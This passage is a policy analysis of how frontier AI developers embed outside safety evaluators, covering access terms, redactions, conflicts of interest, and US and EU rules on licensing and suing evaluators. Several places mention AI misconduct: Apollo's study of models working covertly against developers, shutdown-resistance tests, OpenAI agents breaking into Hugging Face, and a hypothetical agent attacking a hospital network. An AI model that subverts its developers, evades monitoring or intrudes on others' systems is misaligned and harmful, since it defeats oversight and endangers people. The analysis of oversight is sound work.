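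Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what such arrangements should include. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Some signatories were therefore stating terms for their own future work.

The letter has five demands:

1. Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. They should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or take payment that depends on what they find.
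2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies would have a limited time in which to make redactions, and could make them only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
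5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

An ordinary fee is compatible with all five, so evaluators who disagree about taking developers' money could both sign the letter. Funding that continues after a bad report would remove much of the financial reason to give a false pass. But the letter still lets developers choose their evaluators, a choice that Gujarat's reform, among other changes, took away from factories.

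### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a difficult negotiation. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic then became more open. It announced its terms on 15 October.

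Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last restriction to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Having several clients makes an evaluator less dependent on each one, but it also makes sharing secrets with that evaluator riskier for each client.

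Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two organizations have defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

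Only METR has these terms. SecureBio is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to please Anthropic. Accenture, which works with Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty, would not meet the letter's first demand, because it also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to companies.

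### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, a month after Anthropic. The terms differ from one assessor to the next.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
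| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, training data, saved versions of models, staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |
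| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that examine a model's internal workings | Internal models and systems, in a form the announcement leaves vague | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms between an evaluator and a developer. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two sides plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but a developer could use it to turn away a known critic. Transluce can ask to see more than the agreement covers, but OpenAI decides whether to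 allow it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This partly meets the demand in the letter for a route to the board.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception reliably in a released model but miss most of it in an unreleased one. Transluce could publish the first finding but could report the second only to the committee. This matters because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

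Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Their work starts from four claims that OpenAI would like to be able to make: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt. Training data matters for claims like these. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research points out that only someone with such data can tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance.

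UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the logs. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and faulty memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish that fact, which limits how much the company gains by refusing.

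METR has more say over its questions. OpenAI and METR agreed on one training run, and within it METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but the public should not count it as outside scrutiny in the same sense as the work of the other three.

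### The promise of "employee-like access"

Critics soon objected that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce's announcement supports them, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Contact with staff is limited. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx of Nightingale also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, Boise State Public Radio reported.

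OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements are valuable and voluntary, but thinks they fall short of the pledge.

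The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but a weak reason for these particular limits, because Anthropic had already announced much broader terms with METR without any standard. A better defence is that OpenAI's assessors have different tasks and do not all need the same access. But that does little to justify limiting Apollo's access, since Apollo has said that a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

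The dispute about access had begun earlier, when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company told CNBC that the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak attribute the dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach, so talking to evaluators had been part of his job. Both accounts could be accurate if the employees had shared the information at issue with evaluators, but the public statements do not show whether they did.

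Balesni said that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Frightened employees are unlikely to ask the company to add them to a list of people who may speak to Apollo. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would partly solve this. Korbak later called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

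### A report without its evidence

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using staff interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

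Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. In a note reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Some of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

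Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument if METR is right about the risk. But the redactions also served Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much those interests counted relative to safety.

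Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, weeks after Amodei had called for a slower pace and while Anthropic was preparing to go public. It controlled which evidence METR could publish more tightly than what METR could conclude. According to McCandlish, this work began well before the embedding programme and is separate from it, and METR's embedded team has narrower redaction rules. Those rules might still cover much of the same material, since Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

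### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators also have conflicts of interest that do not appear in their contracts with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard deals with these mainly through disclosure. The Forum's founding members include Transluce, METR, SecureBio and RAND. Dave and colleagues note that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

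Section 2.2 requires that the developer of the system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Boeing's certification staff would not meet this condition, but METR and Transluce appear to. Bak-Coleman (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026) objects that the condition covers only the developer being assessed. OpenAI could control the organisation that evaluates Anthropic without violating it, and would have an interest in a harsh report.

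Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shareholdings such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. American heart specialists' guideline panels are stricter. A member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the debate but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

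The fifth item asks whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. The word "simultaneously" excludes a job that ended last month and an offer that starts next month. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous four years. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was still "no".

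Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure, so the general duty in section 2.4 seems to have worked where the specific question failed. The gaps still matter, because an evaluator filling in a checklist is more likely to think of what it mentions. He also objects that no specific question would catch shares held by an evaluator's sister, or stakes in AI companies held by the evaluator's donors. Questions about both would be easy to add.

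Evaluators' desire for future access is much harder to deal with. Nearly all of them want to be invited back, so disclosing it changes nothing. Disclosure also leaves every conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to discount the report by the right amount, which few know how to do.

Outsiders often cannot check the terms either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which used AEF-1 to compare evaluation projects, had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public. Transluce's detailed account of its terms is therefore useful beyond the pilot.

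### A small and like-minded field

Bak-Coleman argues more broadly that members of the forum have ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations, and staff who move between evaluators and developers. He points to a contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered, and to a co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o who had previously consulted for OpenAI.

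He offers no evidence that either person slanted a finding. Some movement of this kind is hard to avoid, since few people learn to inspect a huge training run without having worked at a company that does them. Tech Policy Press raises the more specific problem that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, so a former employee may still gain if the company does well. An evaluator can keep such people off the relevant assessments, though a small organisation may then have nobody left who knows the subject.

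A shared outlook is different from a shared financial interest, and it does not always favour the developer. Many people in this field entered it because they fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and METR's findings about Anthropic were not reassuring. A shared outlook probably affects what evaluators look for more than what they report. People who have spent years discussing how a model might deceive its makers will naturally propose tests for deception. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors is examining whether the company's models treat people unfairly, and rules about fees, shares or job offers would not change that.

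Meeting the letter's demand for several organisations with different viewpoints would help more. The signatories included Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. But developers still decide whom to admit, so a diverse list of signatories does not ensure that people with diverse concerns get inside a company.

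### Access and freedom to publish

The information a company most wants to protect is sometimes the information that best reveals its risks. An evaluator can often see it only by promising not to publish it.

In OpenAI's pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who got deep access to the company's internal code and documentation. OpenAI received a 61-page report. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public got a broad summary and that the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. By contrast, METR could publish anything it liked about DeepSeek-R1 because it had learned no secrets.

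The trade-off between access and freedom to publish is weaker than those two cases suggest. At Anthropic, SecureBio has less access than METR and also needs permission to publish. Freedom to publish there depends partly on how much the company trusts an evaluator and how much it wants the evaluator's name on an assessment. A well-known evaluator can therefore get both more access and more freedom to publish, which is good for scrutiny but makes it harder for newcomers with different concerns to compete.

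No arrangement can keep evidence confidential and also let the public check it, but better terms can reduce what readers lose. If evaluators can publish their conclusions and comment on redactions, as Anthropic's terms with METR allow, readers at least know that evidence is missing. If companies also agreed to release redacted evidence once it had lost its commercial value, others could check the evaluators' work later.

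A second evaluator who sees the same evidence can also help. Suppose a reader thinks a company's monitoring is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and trusts an evaluator who has seen the evidence to judge correctly 80% of the time. One favourable report raises the probability that the monitoring is adequate to 80%. If a second, equally reliable evaluator independently agrees, it rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. But if both evaluators have the same training, methods and assumptions, and would always reach the same verdict, the probability stays at 80%. It is therefore most useful for evaluators to differ in these ways where the public cannot see the evidence.

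The full evidence can also go to someone who can act on it without publishing it first. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them but belongs to the organisation being assessed. In Europe, a draft rule from April 2026 would give the Commission, when it evaluates a general-purpose model, every level of access the developer gives its own employees, including access to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this. The Commission would not need the developer's invitation, and could use its findings even if they were never published.

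## Who holds evaluators to account

An evaluator can be fully independent of the developer and still answer to nobody. If METR misread the logs at Anthropic and wrongly reassured the public, journalists could criticise it and donors could stop funding it. But no regulator has the job of inspecting METR's files, deciding whether it was careless and barring it from evaluating the next model.

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The Federal Trade Commission was such a forum for the privacy-seal company TRUSTe. It charged TRUSTe over the skipped recertifications, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

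An organisation can be transparent without being accountable to anyone. New York employers who publish their bias audits are an example, because the city's hiring law gives nobody the power to penalise a bad result. Independence protects an evaluator's judgement from improper influence, while accountability gives someone the authority to correct it. The two can conflict, because an official who can remove a careless evaluator can also threaten an honest one whose findings are politically awkward.

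The table compares four regimes by who admits evaluators, who sees their work, and who can re-check, remove or sue them. Platform auditors check the largest online platforms every year under the EU's Digital Services Act.

| | California's new laws | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | EU notified bodies | EU platform auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits them | A state agency | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A national authority | Nobody; the platform hires them |
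| Who must receive the report | The company | The Under Secretary and the developer | The developer; authorities learn which certificates were granted or refused | The European Commission, the national regulator and, with redactions, the public |
| Who can re-check | The state agency, after a complaint | The Under Secretary, at any time | The national authority | The Commission can question the auditor |
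| Who can remove them | The state agency | The Under Secretary | The national authority, or the Commission if it fails to act | No regulator |
| Who can sue them | Depends on ordinary state law | After a catastrophe, almost nobody | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |

### California's registry and designation

Governor Newsom signed two laws about evaluators on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). SB 813 became law without the shield against lawsuits that its early drafts offered to certified developers.

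Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 must first register with California's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must disclose their procedures and the basis for any claim that those procedures are accurate. Anyone can report misconduct on the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

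AB 1405 bans some conflicts of interest that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, only asks them to disclose. Auditors could not discuss a job with the audited company during a covered audit. One of METR's evaluators had such discussions with Anthropic while assessing it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped this rule. An auditor can start job talks the day after finishing, and that prospect may influence the report.

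The bigger weakness is the law's definition of a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not count because it measured what a model could do, and neither would SecureBio's. An earlier draft of SB 813 had covered audits of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators may have left the best-known evaluators of dangerous capabilities outside the registry by changing what is audited from the system's behaviour to the company's procedures.

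The auditor must give its report only to the company it audited, so members of the public can complain about an auditor but will rarely have seen its work. Useful complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff.

Licensed accounting firms have a separate route. They satisfy the conflict rules by following their profession's existing standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The board has long experience of disciplining auditors and can threaten the licence a firm needs for all its work, but it knows much more about company accounts than about language models.

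SB 813's designation is voluntary. An applicant must propose its own benchmarks and methods, show technical expertise, and stay free of control by the company it assesses, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO over misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. But no developer has to hire an IVO, so losing the designation matters only if clients or courts come to value it.

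Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought the timetable forward in Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The statutes had allowed until January 2028 for the criteria and January 2029 for the registry. The order cannot bring forward the ban on unregistered audits, which still starts in 2029.

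The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report proposes that licensed IVOs turn state standards into tests, continuously assess the largest developers and send regulators their unredacted findings. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set the baseline instead of the companies, and testing would cover training as well as release.

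These changes would close most of the gaps in the September laws. Developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, and a regulator would see the full report. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that was no longer independent enough, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Independence may be hard to judge. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, and such pressure leaves little evidence for a regulator to find. The recommendations also deal only with catastrophic risk and have no force until the Legislature acts.

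Other states have gone less far or in different directions. Kalkar and colleagues trace Connecticut's pilot to HB 5222, which passed in May 2026. Under the pilot, the state selects the verifiers and sets the risk standards they apply. Virginia has only asked a commission to study whether IVOs would work. Of the enacted state laws that Kalkar and colleagues list, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits, which start in 2028. Mandatory audits guarantee auditors customers, which makes it more important that someone can remove a bad auditor.

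### A federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would create stronger oversight of verifiers than any state has so far. The Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence if that independence was later compromised. Other grounds for compulsory revocation would include a misleading plan, serious failure to follow the plan, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources and audit their own staff for conflicts of interest.

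Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

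Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. This is the closest American proposal to Gujarat's re-checks, but Gujarat's were routine, and the bill does not require any re-checks. If officials order them only after something has gone wrong, verifiers of models that have not yet caused problems will have little to fear.

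Verifiers who lie would face weaker penalties than developers who do. The bill forbids a verifier from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but its fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the verification rules apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would risk losing its licence and being prosecuted under the general law against lying to federal agencies. The risk of losing a licence would not apply to auditors of developers below the top tier, who would not need one.

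The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would choose the Under Secretary. If a verifier reported that a model the administration favoured was unsafe, an Under Secretary who wanted to punish the verifier could claim that its methods were obsolete, which is partly a matter of opinion. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on revocation, and a verifier could presumably challenge the decision in court, but it might lose its clients during the case.

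### European precedents

Under the AI Act, notified bodies answer to both a national authority and the European Commission. The national authority checks a body's competence and independence before designating it, monitors it afterwards, and can suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can investigate doubtful cases and withdraw the designation itself if the national authority will not act. The Commission's power matters because a country may be reluctant to discipline its own inspection industry.

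Few AI systems will go through this process, though. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, the AI Act lets developers assess their own systems. Notified bodies will mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices.

Strict admission rules can also leave too few inspectors. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules for the bodies that check medical devices. So few of them had qualified by 2023 that the EU gave manufacturers of some devices until 2028 to comply. American regulators could face the same problem, since so few organisations test AI models. The FRONTIER Act provides for annual reports by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, on whether there are enough verifiers.

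Private accreditation is another way to hold evaluators to account. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems (their policies and procedures for handling AI). An accreditor such as UKAS can check a certifier against the standard and suspend its accreditation if it falls short. But a certifier can usually sell certificates without accreditation, and many customers will not know to look for it. Certification also covers only the company's procedures, not the fairness or safety of any model.

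The EU's Code of Practice has the weakest oversight of evaluators. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a genuine search finds nobody suitable. The Code requires evaluators to have expertise and good information security, but the developer decides who meets these criteria, and no authority licenses the evaluators. The AI Office can question the developer about its choice, so evaluators answer to the regulator only indirectly, through the developers that hire them.

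The Digital Services Act has the longest record of compulsory yearly audits in this area, with the first reports published in late 2024. A platform's auditor may not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and may not serve it for more than ten years in a row. Accenture could not audit a platform while promoting that platform's products on terms that created a conflict of interest. If the auditor gives a negative opinion, the platform must fix the problem or justify not doing so.

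No regulator licenses these auditors, and the large accounting firms got much of the work. The Commission can demand information from an auditor and fine it for a false answer. However, platforms supply the auditor with the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance, so an auditor can follow every conflict-of-interest rule and still apply a measure that its client chose.

### When a verified model causes harm

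Suppose a designated IVO in California audits a developer's safety controls and finds them adequate. Four months later an unsupervised agent running on the developer's model breaks into a hospital group's network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The system that dispenses drugs fails, and 60 patients die.

Under SB 813, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the families' lawsuit. A legal summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour, though it calls the meaning of the phrase unclear. The audit could also help the families, who could obtain it through the lawsuit and use the description of its limitations that AB 1405 requires. If the auditor wrote that it had seen no logs from unsupervised agents, the families could argue that the developer knew about the gap and carried on.

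The first drafts would have treated the same audit very differently. In one, certification was a complete defence, so the families would have lost however careless the developer had been. A later draft created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the families could rebut with evidence. This was a smaller concession to developers than it sounds, because families who allege negligence have to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would probably have mattered most in weak cases, by helping developers end them early.

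The IVO has a contract with the developer but not with the families. California's Supreme Court held in 1992, in a case about the accounting firm Arthur Young, that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, though it can be liable to people it meant to influence. That case concerned investors' financial losses, but courts tend to be more willing to compensate physical injury. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them. But the hospital's patients had never heard of the IVO, so they could not have relied on its report. SB 813 does not help them here, because breaking a standard under it does not by itself create liability.

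A private accreditor that had approved the IVO would have to consider suspending its accreditation, but the accreditor would be even further removed from the families. The state agency is also well protected, because SB 813 requires it to publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system, and California law generally bars claims against public bodies for granting a licence or failing to revoke one. The agency would have to explain itself to the Legislature and could end the IVO's designation.

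The families' realistic claim is therefore against the developer, which is enough if the developer can pay. The version of the model that caused the harm may also matter. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the evaluator assessed. This is sensible, but it would let an IVO deny responsibility for a model that the developer had updated since the assessment.

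Under the FRONTIER Act, the families could probably still sue the developer, since the bill preserves generally applicable state laws. A licensed verifier would be immune unless the families could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a statute that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not have committed wilful misconduct. The verifier would still lose its licence unless the developer had ignored its advice on how to fix the fault.

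The immunity has odd limits. It covers only losses from catastrophic risks, so if 40 patients had died instead of 60, the families might be able to sue the verifier under ordinary law. If the agent had destroyed $3 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the verifier, even for deliberately lying, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury.

### The debate over gatekeeper liability

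Legal scholars use the term gatekeeper for an outside party, such as an auditor, that can stop a client's misconduct by withholding its approval. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes a long dispute about when gatekeepers should be liable for harm they fail to prevent. Some scholars, usually with auditors in mind, would hold them liable only for negligence and leave the rest to regulators. Others point to the credit rating agencies before 2008 and favour strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays for the harm even if it was not careless, perhaps up to a cap.

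Strict liability for AI evaluators would spare courts from deciding whether an evaluator's methods were good enough, and it would give evaluators, who know their methods best, a reason to improve them. But it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million for an assessment, and even after careful work there is a 0.1% chance that the model causes $20 billion in damage. The evaluator's expected liability is $20 million, twenty times its fee. An evaluator that could pay the damages would refuse the job, but one with only $5 million to lose would face an expected cost of $5,000 and would accept. Strict liability would therefore tend to select the evaluators with the least to lose.

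Capping liability would not help much. If the most a verifier could owe were ten times its fee, its expected cost would be $10,000, too little to pay for even a few days of extra testing. Liability works better for common, moderate harms. An auditor of hiring software with a 5% chance of facing $4 million in discrimination claims has an expected cost of $200,000. That is enough to justify more careful work, and an insurer could cover it.

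Langenbucher also rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers, contrasting the "rule-bound world" of finance with AI, where the rules are still changing. Changing rules also make negligence hard to judge, because a court needs a standard of careful work to compare the evaluator with. Accountants have detailed rule books, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to score a model that cheats. An evaluator that could be sued might run only the tests on an accepted list, since nobody could blame it for missing a danger the list left out.

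Langenbucher would rely more on rules that apply before harm occurs. Gatekeepers would have to be accredited and meet independence requirements like those for notified bodies. They would disclose their methods and standards in aggregate and give each client a short certificate or score. Client companies would set up something like a board's audit committee to help lawyers and engineers understand each other's findings.

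The strongest case for the FRONTIER Act's immunity is that small nonprofits could not insure against a catastrophe, and without protection the best of them might decline to become verifiers. Victims can still claim from the developer, and a developer large enough to need a licensed verifier is usually the better defendant.

But the immunity goes further than that argument supports. A verifier that lies deserves no more protection from lawsuits by owners of destroyed property than from lawsuits by injured patients. Lawsuits also make evidence public, which matters because the bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials held by the government from freedom-of-information requests. The public would see a redacted report, and could learn about a verifier's mistakes mainly through the official who had licensed it. The EU instead requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance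 unless the state assumes the liability.

### One national forum or many

AI companies and their allies often object that state laws create a patchwork of conflicting rules. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the sponsors of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made this argument in 2025. The Senate removed the ban from that year's budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Experts advising California replied that a state could align its standards with other jurisdictions and still protect its residents.

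SB 813 tries to limit duplicate work by requiring the agency, as far as practicable, to follow existing audit standards and accept work that an auditor has already done to meet similar requirements elsewhere. The objection to differing state rules is stronger for some rules than for others. If California requires a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, and another state requires 24 months, an evaluator can satisfy both by waiting 24. If two states require different tests of the same property, the evaluator has to run both, and the company pays twice for little extra safety.

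Separate state regimes also weaken the threat of removal. An auditor that California removes could move its business to Illinois unless officials there checked its record. A national licence would prevent this, but auditors would then answer only to the Under Secretary, and no state could require a second opinion if that official were lax.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state requirements for developers extends to independent verification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. SB 813 would probably survive because its duties fall on verifiers. Illinois's mandatory audits would not, and California could not adopt the mandatory verification its experts recommended in November. State attorneys general would keep a smaller role, in which they could opt in to receive verifiers' reports and could sue developers, but not verifiers, for breaking the verification rules.

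Sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. It has support in both parties, since Obernolte is a Republican and Lori Trahan a Democrat, so the licensing rules may well return. The limits on state law are likely to be harder to pass. The FRONTIER Act would override California's SB 53, whose author, state senator Scott Wiener, is about to join the House and has pledged to introduce his own AI safety legislation. President Trump would also have to sign any bill, and he called the recent appeals to slow AI development a "conspiracy", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

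California may act first. Its legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and the power to shut models down, but he did not mention licensing verifiers in his statement on the recommendations.

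## Other ways to appoint and pay evaluators

Licences and registers determine who may evaluate AI systems, but under most American schemes the developer would still choose and pay its evaluator. An evaluator in that position has a financial reason to be honest only if q × P, the expected cost of being caught giving a false pass, is at least (a − b) × V, the future business it expects to lose by reporting a fail. Reformers have proposed at least five arrangements that would change one of these terms. The proposals also differ in who would choose the target property.

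### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay for evaluations without letting them pick the evaluator. Companies would pay fees into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their models need. The fund's administrator would invite designated evaluators to bid by submitting test plans. A committee would reject bids with weak methods, security or expertise, and compare prices only among the rest. A company could object to the committee's choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not name a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator in stages, for example after data collection and on delivery of the report.

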